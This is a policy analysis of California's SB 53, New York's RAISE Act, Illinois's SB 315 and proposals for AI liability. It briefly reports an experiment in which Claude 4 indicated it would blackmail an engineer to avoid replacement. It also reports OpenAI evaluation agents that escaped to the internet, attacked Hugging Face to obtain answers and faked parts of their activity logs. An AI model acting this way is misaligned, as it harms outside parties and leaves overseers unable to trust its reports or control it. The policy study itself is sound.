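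SB 53 requires large developers to publish, follow and annually review a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects model weights and uses outside assessors.

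When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outsiders were involved in them. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of risks from models it uses internally. It can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what it removed and why.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with model weights, injury or death after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get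 around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

The whistleblower rules cover employees who are responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Other employees have only California's general protections, which mostly cover reports of violations of law.

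Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A company with $300 million in revenue that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations must still publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents. If it fails to report one, it breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

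SB 53 also revives CalCompute, a plan from SB 1047 for a public computing cluster that would give researchers more computing power. A 14-member consortium must deliver a design by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature funds the work.

| SB 1047 | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Covers models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million | Covers developers above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Compute threshold kept, cost test replaced |
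| Safety protocol before training, with reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Published framework, with no required level of safety | Weakened |
| No public report at each release | Public report at each release | Added |
| Ability to shut a model down | None | Dropped |
| No release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | None | Dropped |
| Independent audit every year from 2026 | Framework describes any use of outside assessors | Dropped |
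| Incident reports within 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mostly weakened |
| Whistleblower protection includes contractors and unpaid advisers | Only employees who manage safety risks | Weakened |
| Penalties of 10% to 30% of computing cost, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed | Lower cap, earlier trigger |
| Cloud companies identify large customers | None | Dropped |
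| Board of Frontier Models | Department of Technology recommends new definitions to legislators | Weakened |
| CalCompute | CalCompute | Kept |

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in that the attorney general can seek a penalty before any harm occurs if a developer fails to provide a required document or follow its own framework. But its penalties are much smaller. For a model with computing costs of $200 million, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been twenty times SB 53's.

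### How the bill changed in 2025

The state senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 when the bill covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute. Wiener added the transparency rules in July, after the experts had reported (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). So the unanimous vote is not evidence that senators supported those rules.

The July bill was stronger than the final law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required companies to publish their assessments of risks from internal use, given contractors whistleblower protection, and allowed the attorney general to change which developers the law covered. The committee proposed additions on 16 July, including annual audits from 2030. It also proposed the first revenue threshold, at $100 million, to spare start-ups.

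By early September legislators had removed the audits, the protection for contractors and the attorney general's power over the definition. They had also raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, made the internal assessments confidential and narrowed the definition of an incident. A few changes made the bill stricter. Legislators lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and explicitly required companies to comply with their own frameworks.

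The senate approved the final text on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Wiener's office had announced almost the same result, 29 to 9, for SB 1047. Asking for less therefore made little difference to senators, who had already been willing to pass the stronger bill, but the governor signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047.

### Companies and trade groups

Anthropic supported SB 53 outright, after cautiously favouring SB 1047. OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Neither OpenAI nor Meta appears in the Assembly committee's September lists of supporters and opponents.

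Trade groups opposed the bill more openly. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA opposed it unless legislators changed it further. In a joint letter, the last three welcomed the amendments but called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also objected that the revenue threshold left out small developers of dangerous models, quoting the governor's experts in support.

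Andreessen Horowitz made nearly the opposite complaint. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, told Fortune (2025) that the law could squeeze out start-ups and lead to fifty different sets of state rules. The concern about differing state rules is plausible, but the one about start-ups is weaker because the law requires no framework from start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue and places no duties on those that train models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

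*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to industry lobbying. The committee's account supports this, since it lists the changes as responses to opponents. The trade groups still did not endorse the bill.

### What else had changed

The expert report gave Newsom the evidence he had asked for in his veto message, but legislators did not follow it closely. They set a revenue threshold despite the report's warning about company size, and they dropped the audits even though the experts had stressed independent evaluation. Newsom signed the bill anyway, so its low cost to companies probably mattered more to him than how closely it followed the report.

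Federal policy had changed too. In his veto message, Newsom had pointed to work under way at the US AI Safety Institute. By September 2025, President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Congress had debated blocking state AI laws but had passed no rules of its own. When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

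The models were more capable, and the evidence of danger was less hypothetical. The Assembly committee cited an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Companies also had less to lose from a rule requiring safety frameworks, because the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, already required its signatories to write them.

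SB 53 faced weaker political opposition than SB 1047. Eight California members of Congress had written to Newsom against SB 1047, but they seem not to have done the same for SB 53. The Secure AI Project also replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor.

All these changes made a signature more likely, so the comparison cannot show how much of the result came from the smaller request. It does show that Newsom was willing to sign a state law on frontier models.

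### Does it only write existing practice into law?

Critics can fairly object that SB 53 requires leading companies to do what they already did, and its supporters described it in similar terms. Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many others already followed, and a press release from Senator Scott Wiener said it "codifies these voluntary commitments". The Assembly committee read the bill as requiring developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, so a company could comply with a framework that committed it to little.

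Supporters reply that the law makes developers' published promises enforceable. Before 2026, a large developer that promised outside testing before every release in its framework, then skipped it to beat a rival, would have risked embarrassment. Now the attorney general can seek a penalty for breaking that promise or for knowingly misleading the public about the testing. Anthropic argued that without such a law, competition would push companies to cut back their safety programmes.

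SB 53 holds a company to the safety promises it publishes, but the company can change them. If it removes testing from its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, though the law does not require the reasons to be good. This makes a retreat from safety commitments easier to see but does not prevent it. The law may also encourage companies to promise less, since they would then have fewer promises to break. In July 2026, KQED reported a warning from the Future of Life Institute that many frontier developers were quietly retreating from their safety commitments.

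### The first year in force

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its first serious test came that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to LawAI, OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking ability and had turned off safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the evaluation. According to Mission Local, around 700 agents took part, and some faked parts of their activity logs.

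At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents, which the law also did not cover.

The state's reading is defensible. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so only the clause on deception could apply, and it requires a materially greater catastrophic risk. But the test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke the agents into deceiving OpenAI, so officials could have decided that the clause applied. The July 2025 text would probably have required a report, because it covered deception whether or not catastrophic risk had increased, and it also covered a loss of control that damaged property rights. The cuts that legislators made to satisfy opponents therefore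 weakened the law in practice within a year.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since he wrote the bill and was running for Congress. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that the bill would have started the work on mandatory audits. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047.

Compliance with the publishing duties is also uncertain. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the OpenAI attack, but by early December 2026 no penalty under SB 53 seems to have followed, and no court seems to have ruled on the law. The state's first summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027. *California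 AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments that reduced the number of protected employees.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked legislators to strengthen SB 53, which it had declined to support before it was signed. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require companies to monitor those models for behavior that could breach a third party's security and expose its data. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Legislators had only days left in their session, and SB 53's text appears not to have changed.

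Legislators passed two bills that partly restored the audits. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 813 sets up a system of state-approved auditors whom developers may hire, and a court may consider such an audit if someone later sues. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029. Neither bill requires developers to have an audit.

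Newsom went further on 18 September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), in which he described SB 53 as a set of "baseline requirements" and cited AI agents that had defeated their developers' security. He told state agencies to draft recommendations for measures including compulsory verification, wider incident reporting and a kill switch. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) points out that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.

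The recommendations, published on 18 November, include independent oversight, enforceable safety standards and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). They would also ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027. A California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators voted to bring it in sooner.

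## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a frontier-model bill, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. The New York bill would have required much more of companies than SB 53 did, and it repeated the most contested part of SB 1047, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated it down to something close to SB 53. In 2026 Illinois also followed SB 53 but added mandatory audits.

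### What New York's legislators passed

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. An industry-funded group later campaigned against Bores. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices reproduce a known biological threat. The Senate passed the bill 58 to 1 and the Assembly passed it 119 to 22, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*.

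The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The definition also included models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, if the computing power cost more than $5 million.

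Before deploying a frontier model, a company had to write and publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not deploy the model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a crime by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention. "Deploy" covered public releases and also a company's own use of a model for most purposes other than developing or testing it.

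The bill did not define "unreasonable", so a court would have had to decide how much risk was too much. Hochul's complaint that the bill was not specific enough is partly justified here. But she could have asked legislators to define the term, and the final law instead drops the ban.

### What Hochul's agreement changed

Hochul used nearly all the time she had to decide, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reported that technology companies lobbied her during that time and that she proposed scaling the bill back. She signed the June text on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. This was a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

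The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the June provisions. California and New York now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The June text was to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after the signing, but Hochul didn't sign the amendments until 27 March. On a literal reading, New York had a ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models for those eight days, though nobody seems to have tried to enforce it.

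| Provision | New York, June 2025 | New York, final law | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | A model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as New York's final law |
| Ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Before deployment | From 2027, not tied to a release | From 2028, not tied to a release |
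| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York's final law |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Main agency | Attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services, and attorney general | Existing emergency management agency, and attorney general |
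| Registration and fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | No | No | Yes |

New York's final law kept a similar structure for fines but made them much smaller. If a large developer concealed three serious incidents, the June text allowed fines of up to $10 million for the first and $30 million for each of the others, or $70 million in total. The final law allows up to $7 million, and California's allows up to $3 million.

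The agreement also freed some companies from most of the duties. Under the June text, a start-up that had spent $150 million training a model and earned $200 million a year would have had to meet every duty. Under the final law, as in California, it has only the lighter duties, and the attorney general cannot seek a fine if it ignores them.

Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline but narrowed the definition of an incident, so companies will have fewer to report. The June definition included a model acting on its own initiative and a critical failure of a company's controls, as long as the incident gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. That would probably have covered the worst known incident of the year, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. The final law uses SB 53's definition, which California officials read as excluding that attack. If the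 deadline doesn't apply to an incident that serious, it is not very useful.

Some of the new provisions are stricter than the June text. The threshold for a catastrophe is now more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of 100. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. They must also register, name their main owners and pay a share of the cost of oversight.

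The law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they register. The state cannot refuse to register a company because its model is unsafe, so registration does not work as a safety licence. The new office can fine an unregistered company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and the companies covered have revenue of at least $500 million.

The office can also write rules, including new requirements to report or publish information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this authority as broad. The rulemaking power may be the most important addition, because officials could ask for more information about serious incidents without waiting for legislators. They could not use it to bring back the deployment ban, because the ban was not a reporting rule.

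### Preparing for January 2027

Although New York cut parts of the bill, it has put visible effort into enforcement. In September 2026 Hochul announced the first full-time employee of the new office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). He is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register.

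A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) names Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in James's office, as the unit's incoming head and says hiring was still under way. In September, James's office had also publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development. This reporting portal makes up for a little of what the law lacks, but it gives workers no new protection against dismissal.

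Hochul has also announced a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The state plans to bring together more than 80 researchers there, according to the Chinese-language article *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). If the centre gets enough access to models, it could provide some of the outside scrutiny that the law does not require.

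The public will learn less about incidents than the state does. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a post on a blog critical of the industry, objects that New York exempts incident reports from its public-records law. DIGIT will publish anonymised totals each year from 2028. California also keeps its reports confidential. There are sound reasons to hide the details of a security flaw, but neither state lets outsiders check whether officials responded well to a particular incident.

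At the September announcement, Hochul responded to that summer's attacks by AI agents, saying the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down. DIGIT's rule-making power probably does not cover a kill switch, so Hochul would need legislators to pass another bill. California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required a kill switch.

### The companies change sides

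According to 張, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year, then declared their support about a month after Hochul signed it. The article includes no lobbying records and presents the year of opposition as common knowledge, so it is better evidence about the industry in general than about each company. The position of Tech:NYC, a trade group for the city's technology companies, is more clearly documented. In January 2026 it called the proposed DIGIT office "forward-thinking" and praised Hochul for balancing innovation with common-sense protections (Tech:NYC, 2026).

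By then legislators had already introduced the bill that would replace the June text. The companies had opposed a law with a deployment ban and $30 million fines, but came to support one with no ban and fines a tenth as large. They also had to comply with SB 53 from 1 January 2026, so a near-copy in New York added few requirements beyond faster incident reports and a registration fee. OpenAI and Anthropic told the *New York Times* that similar laws in two large state economies were good for the policy environment.

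Their support has limits. 張 reports that at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026, representatives of all four companies could not promise to hold back a model that failed independent safety tests. The deployment ban in the June text would have imposed a similar obligation. McDonough (2026), in *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing*, describes the council as wanting to be at the forefront of AI regulation. The council can pursue this because the RAISE Act, unlike the California and Illinois laws, does not stop cities from passing their own rules.

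The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the council should consider whether its bills were necessary now that the state had the RAISE Act (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). The Chamber also objected that some of the bills covered ordinary chatbots and included possible criminal penalties. Still, this is an example of a modest law making it easier to argue against a stronger one.

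### Illinois adds audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports. The bill had been an empty placeholder since January 2025. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first amendment with its new content on 11 May 2026, and the House approved the bill 16 days later.

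The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats, almost word for word, California's and New York's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) says the law is modelled on those two states' laws. The Illinois law takes the 72-hour deadline, the fines, and the registration and fees from New York. Its whistleblower protection comes from California and includes an anonymous channel inside each large developer and monthly updates for employees who use it.

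Under a new requirement, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The auditor must have access to expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict copying or removal. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets a redacted copy, so regulators may not see everything the auditor found.

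An auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, not whether its models are safe. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test, before each release, whether the model can help with biological weapons. The auditor can check whether staff ran the tests and whether managers acted on the results. If the framework sets a very high threshold for calling a model dangerous, the company can release a risky model and still pass the audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to independent verification. That is accurate, but the company still writes the promises that the auditor verifies.

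The argument for audits is that, under the other two laws, almost nobody outside a company checks what it reports about itself. AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits* quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, as saying that AI companies "grade their own homework". Pritzker mainly presented the law as making Illinois a national leader in "setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

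The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Eleven Republicans sponsored it, including the party's leaders in both houses. Seven of the eight Republican senators among them signed on only after the Senate had voted, so the long list of sponsors is better evidence of how safe the bill had become to support than of who built it. Apart from the five senators who voted no, opponents had little effect on the result, and they had little time to organise.

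Illinois legislators narrowed their proposals in a different way. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of SB 315, had earlier introduced a broader bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which combined audits of frontier developers with child-protection plans for large chatbot providers. SB 315 kept the audits but dropped the chatbot provisions.

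### Do modest laws get stronger as they spread?

In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the California, New York and Michigan bills and thought their differences showed the debate was still unsettled. Less than a year later, New York had moved most of the way to California's position. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this a remarkably rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other places adopt rules that California made first.

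Both states went further than SB 53. New York added a shorter deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and a dedicated office, and Illinois kept the deadline and fines and added audits. But the final RAISE Act is much weaker than the bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025. SB 53 helped weaken that bill by giving Hochul a ready-made alternative, though it also gave Illinois legislators a base to build on.

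The governors' role may explain part of the difference. In both California and New York, legislators voted by wide margins to ban the release of dangerous models, and the governor stopped the ban. Illinois legislators never sent Pritzker such a ban. Audits are a smaller demand because they cannot keep a model off the market, so Illinois does not show that the template can be extended to include a ban, the provision that companies and governors resisted most.

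Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states. If so, one state can raise the standard for the whole country by passing a stricter law. Illinois also tried to protect its audit requirement by letting companies comply with an equivalent federal standard instead only if that standard requires audits at least as strict. Congress could still override the Illinois law directly.

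Coverage can grow without any change to the legislation. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), only a few companies probably meet the thresholds now, but the number could rise quickly by 2030 as more developers train large models and earn more from them.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, views the three laws positively. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), John Bailey calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. On this view, modest first laws are useful because legislators do not yet know which precautions to require. The argument is stronger if the laws produce information that legislators then use. So far they have produced little such information, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

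The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* is more sceptical and mocks the template's concern with a "semi-sentient" model that evades its developer's control. The article came out before OpenAI's agents escaped their test, and the concern looks less fanciful now. But copying a bill can also spread its mistakes. Illinois legislators had already copied California's definition when they voted in May 2026, two months before the attack exposed the gap in it. Three states now have the same gap, and each legislature would have to close it separately, though in New York DIGIT could use its rule-making power instead.

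There are also few cases, and the states acted under different conditions. By the time Illinois voted, Anthropic had announced Mythos and its hacking abilities, which might have persuaded legislators to ask for audits even if New York had never passed a law. California legislators, who voted after the Hugging Face attack, still passed only a voluntary verification scheme. CSIS lists frontier-model bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Those bills may show whether other states treat audits as part of the template or as a local addition.

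## Liability proposals

SB 53 lets California fine a developer that breaks its reporting duties, but doesn't increase what the developer owes people its models injure. Many advocates want to change that. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for precautions that work, so legislators don't have to choose them. Legislative staff argue in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) that the threat of lawsuits motivates companies to invest in testing and keep watching for risks. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), an advocacy group, adds that liability makes companies think about safety while they design a product, not only after it fails.

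### How liability changes spending on safety

Negligence law makes a developer pay only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay however careful it was. Product liability often falls between the two, because the injured person must prove that the product was defective but not that the developer was careless. A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions, such as passing an outside inspection.

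Suppose an accident with a model would cause $1 billion of damage and has a 10% chance of happening if the developer does no safety work. Spending $20 million on safety lowers the chance to 5%, and spending $40 million lowers it to 2%. The table shows the developer's expected cost in millions of dollars, which is its safety spending plus the chance of an accident multiplied by what it would have to pay. The negligence columns assume that courts regard $40 million as reasonable care.

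| Safety spending | Strict liability, developer can pay in full | Negligence, developer can pay in full | Strict liability, developer can pay $500 million | Negligence, developer can pay $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 70 | 70 | 45 | 45 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

A developer that can pay in full will spend $40 million under either strict liability or negligence. The developer bears the remaining 2% risk under strict liability, while victims bear it under negligence. Negligence also depends on courts knowing how much care is enough. If judges accepted $20 million because other companies spent that amount, the developer would spend only that much.

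A safe harbour has the same weakness. If a certificate required only the first $20 million of safety work and then protected the developer from all claims, the developer would spend $20 million and leave the risk at 5%.

The incentive changes when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. Under strict liability, a developer with $500 million available does best to spend only $20 million on precautions, because further precautions would mostly prevent losses it could never pay for. Under negligence, it still does best to spend $40 million, because that frees it from all liability. A developer with only $200 million available does best to spend nothing under either rule.

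*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes making more money available for claims through an insurer that the frontier companies would own together. The insurer would enforce safety standards and review members' incidents, and each company would have a financial reason to care whether its rivals are careful. A large enough disaster could still exhaust the shared fund.

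### The European directive

The European Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive in September 2022, as a companion to the AI Act. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the directive would mainly have helped claimants prove their cases under each country's existing law. It would not have introduced strict liability. A court could order a company to hand over technical documents if a claim was plausible, even before the claimant sued. If the claimant proved the other elements, such as fault and damage, the court could presume that the fault had caused the damage unless the company showed otherwise.

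These changes were modest and left large gaps. For AI outside the high-risk category, the presumption applied only if causation was excessively difficult to prove. The directive also seemed to exclude harm from decisions people made on an AI system's recommendation, although they often follow such recommendations without much scrutiny.

In July 2024 the Commission sent governments and the European Parliament an updated version of its AI liability proposal, which matched the finished AI Act and gave more responsibility to companies that deploy AI (Bird & Bird, *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). On 11 February 2025 it announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Poland, which then chaired meetings of the member states' governments, had been willing to continue, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission approved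 the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October (Council of the European Union, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals*, 2025).

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). This objection is weak, because without the directive each country keeps its own rules. The Commission was also trying to simplify EU law, and IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* notes that technology companies had pushed for this. US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris just before the announcement, but the proposal was already in trouble.

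The EU still has a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand can be liable without fault, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. The company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses or damage to business property. A customer may therefore have a claim under the directive if an AI agent deletes their family photographs, but must rely on other national law if it loses their savings on a bad trade.

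The debate resumed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in the European Parliament on 22 October, Socialist and Green members asked for a new liability law, and the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Virkkunen had repeatedly made a similar point at a summit in Dublin the week before (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). But the AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, so it does not settle who pays for harm it fails to prevent.

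### American bills

The main federal proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue AI developers in federal court. A developer would be liable if it designed a system carelessly, failed to warn of foreseeable risks or broke an express promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if it had taken "all possible care".

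Under the bill, courts could infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, without proof of what went wrong inside the model. A product that broke a safety law would count as defective with respect to the risks that law addressed, but obeying the law would not guarantee protection from liability. Developers could not use contracts to waive customers' rights. If a developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the business that deployed its system could have to pay instead, which would give businesses a reason to avoid financially weak suppliers.

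The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) defines AI broadly enough to cover much ordinary software, so it is much less targeted than SB 53. Yet it fits the Hugging Face attack badly, because it applies to a product's design at the time of sale or distribution, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. BillTrack50's *US S2937* shows that the bill has been in committee since the day it was introduced, and in late August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed its status as introduced. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

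The Future of Life Institute (2026) published a narrower model bill in July. It would apply strict liability only to developers of general-purpose models above 10^26 operations, and only after a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. The bill would exempt small companies and ordinary accidents, but strict liability would then cover only the disasters that developers are least able to pay for.

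Companies disagree about how far liability should go. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing Illinois bills on liability for AI catastrophes (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The frontier law that Illinois adopted three months later relies on audits and fines. Stanciuc reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

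By October the Trump administration had also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects this to lead to conflict over who pays. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability could discourage open-source AI and lead AI companies to compete with their own customers. A developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes may well prefer to run the service itself.

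### California's SB 813

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally proposed to reduce liability for harm caused by certified AI systems. Under the March 2025 version, California's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, anyone the victim sued could use the certification as a complete defence, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify.

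Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee illustrated what this could mean with the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer. Staff also expected certifiers to lower their standards to attract customers, and companies to avoid looking for dangers so that nobody could accuse them of causing harm on purpose.

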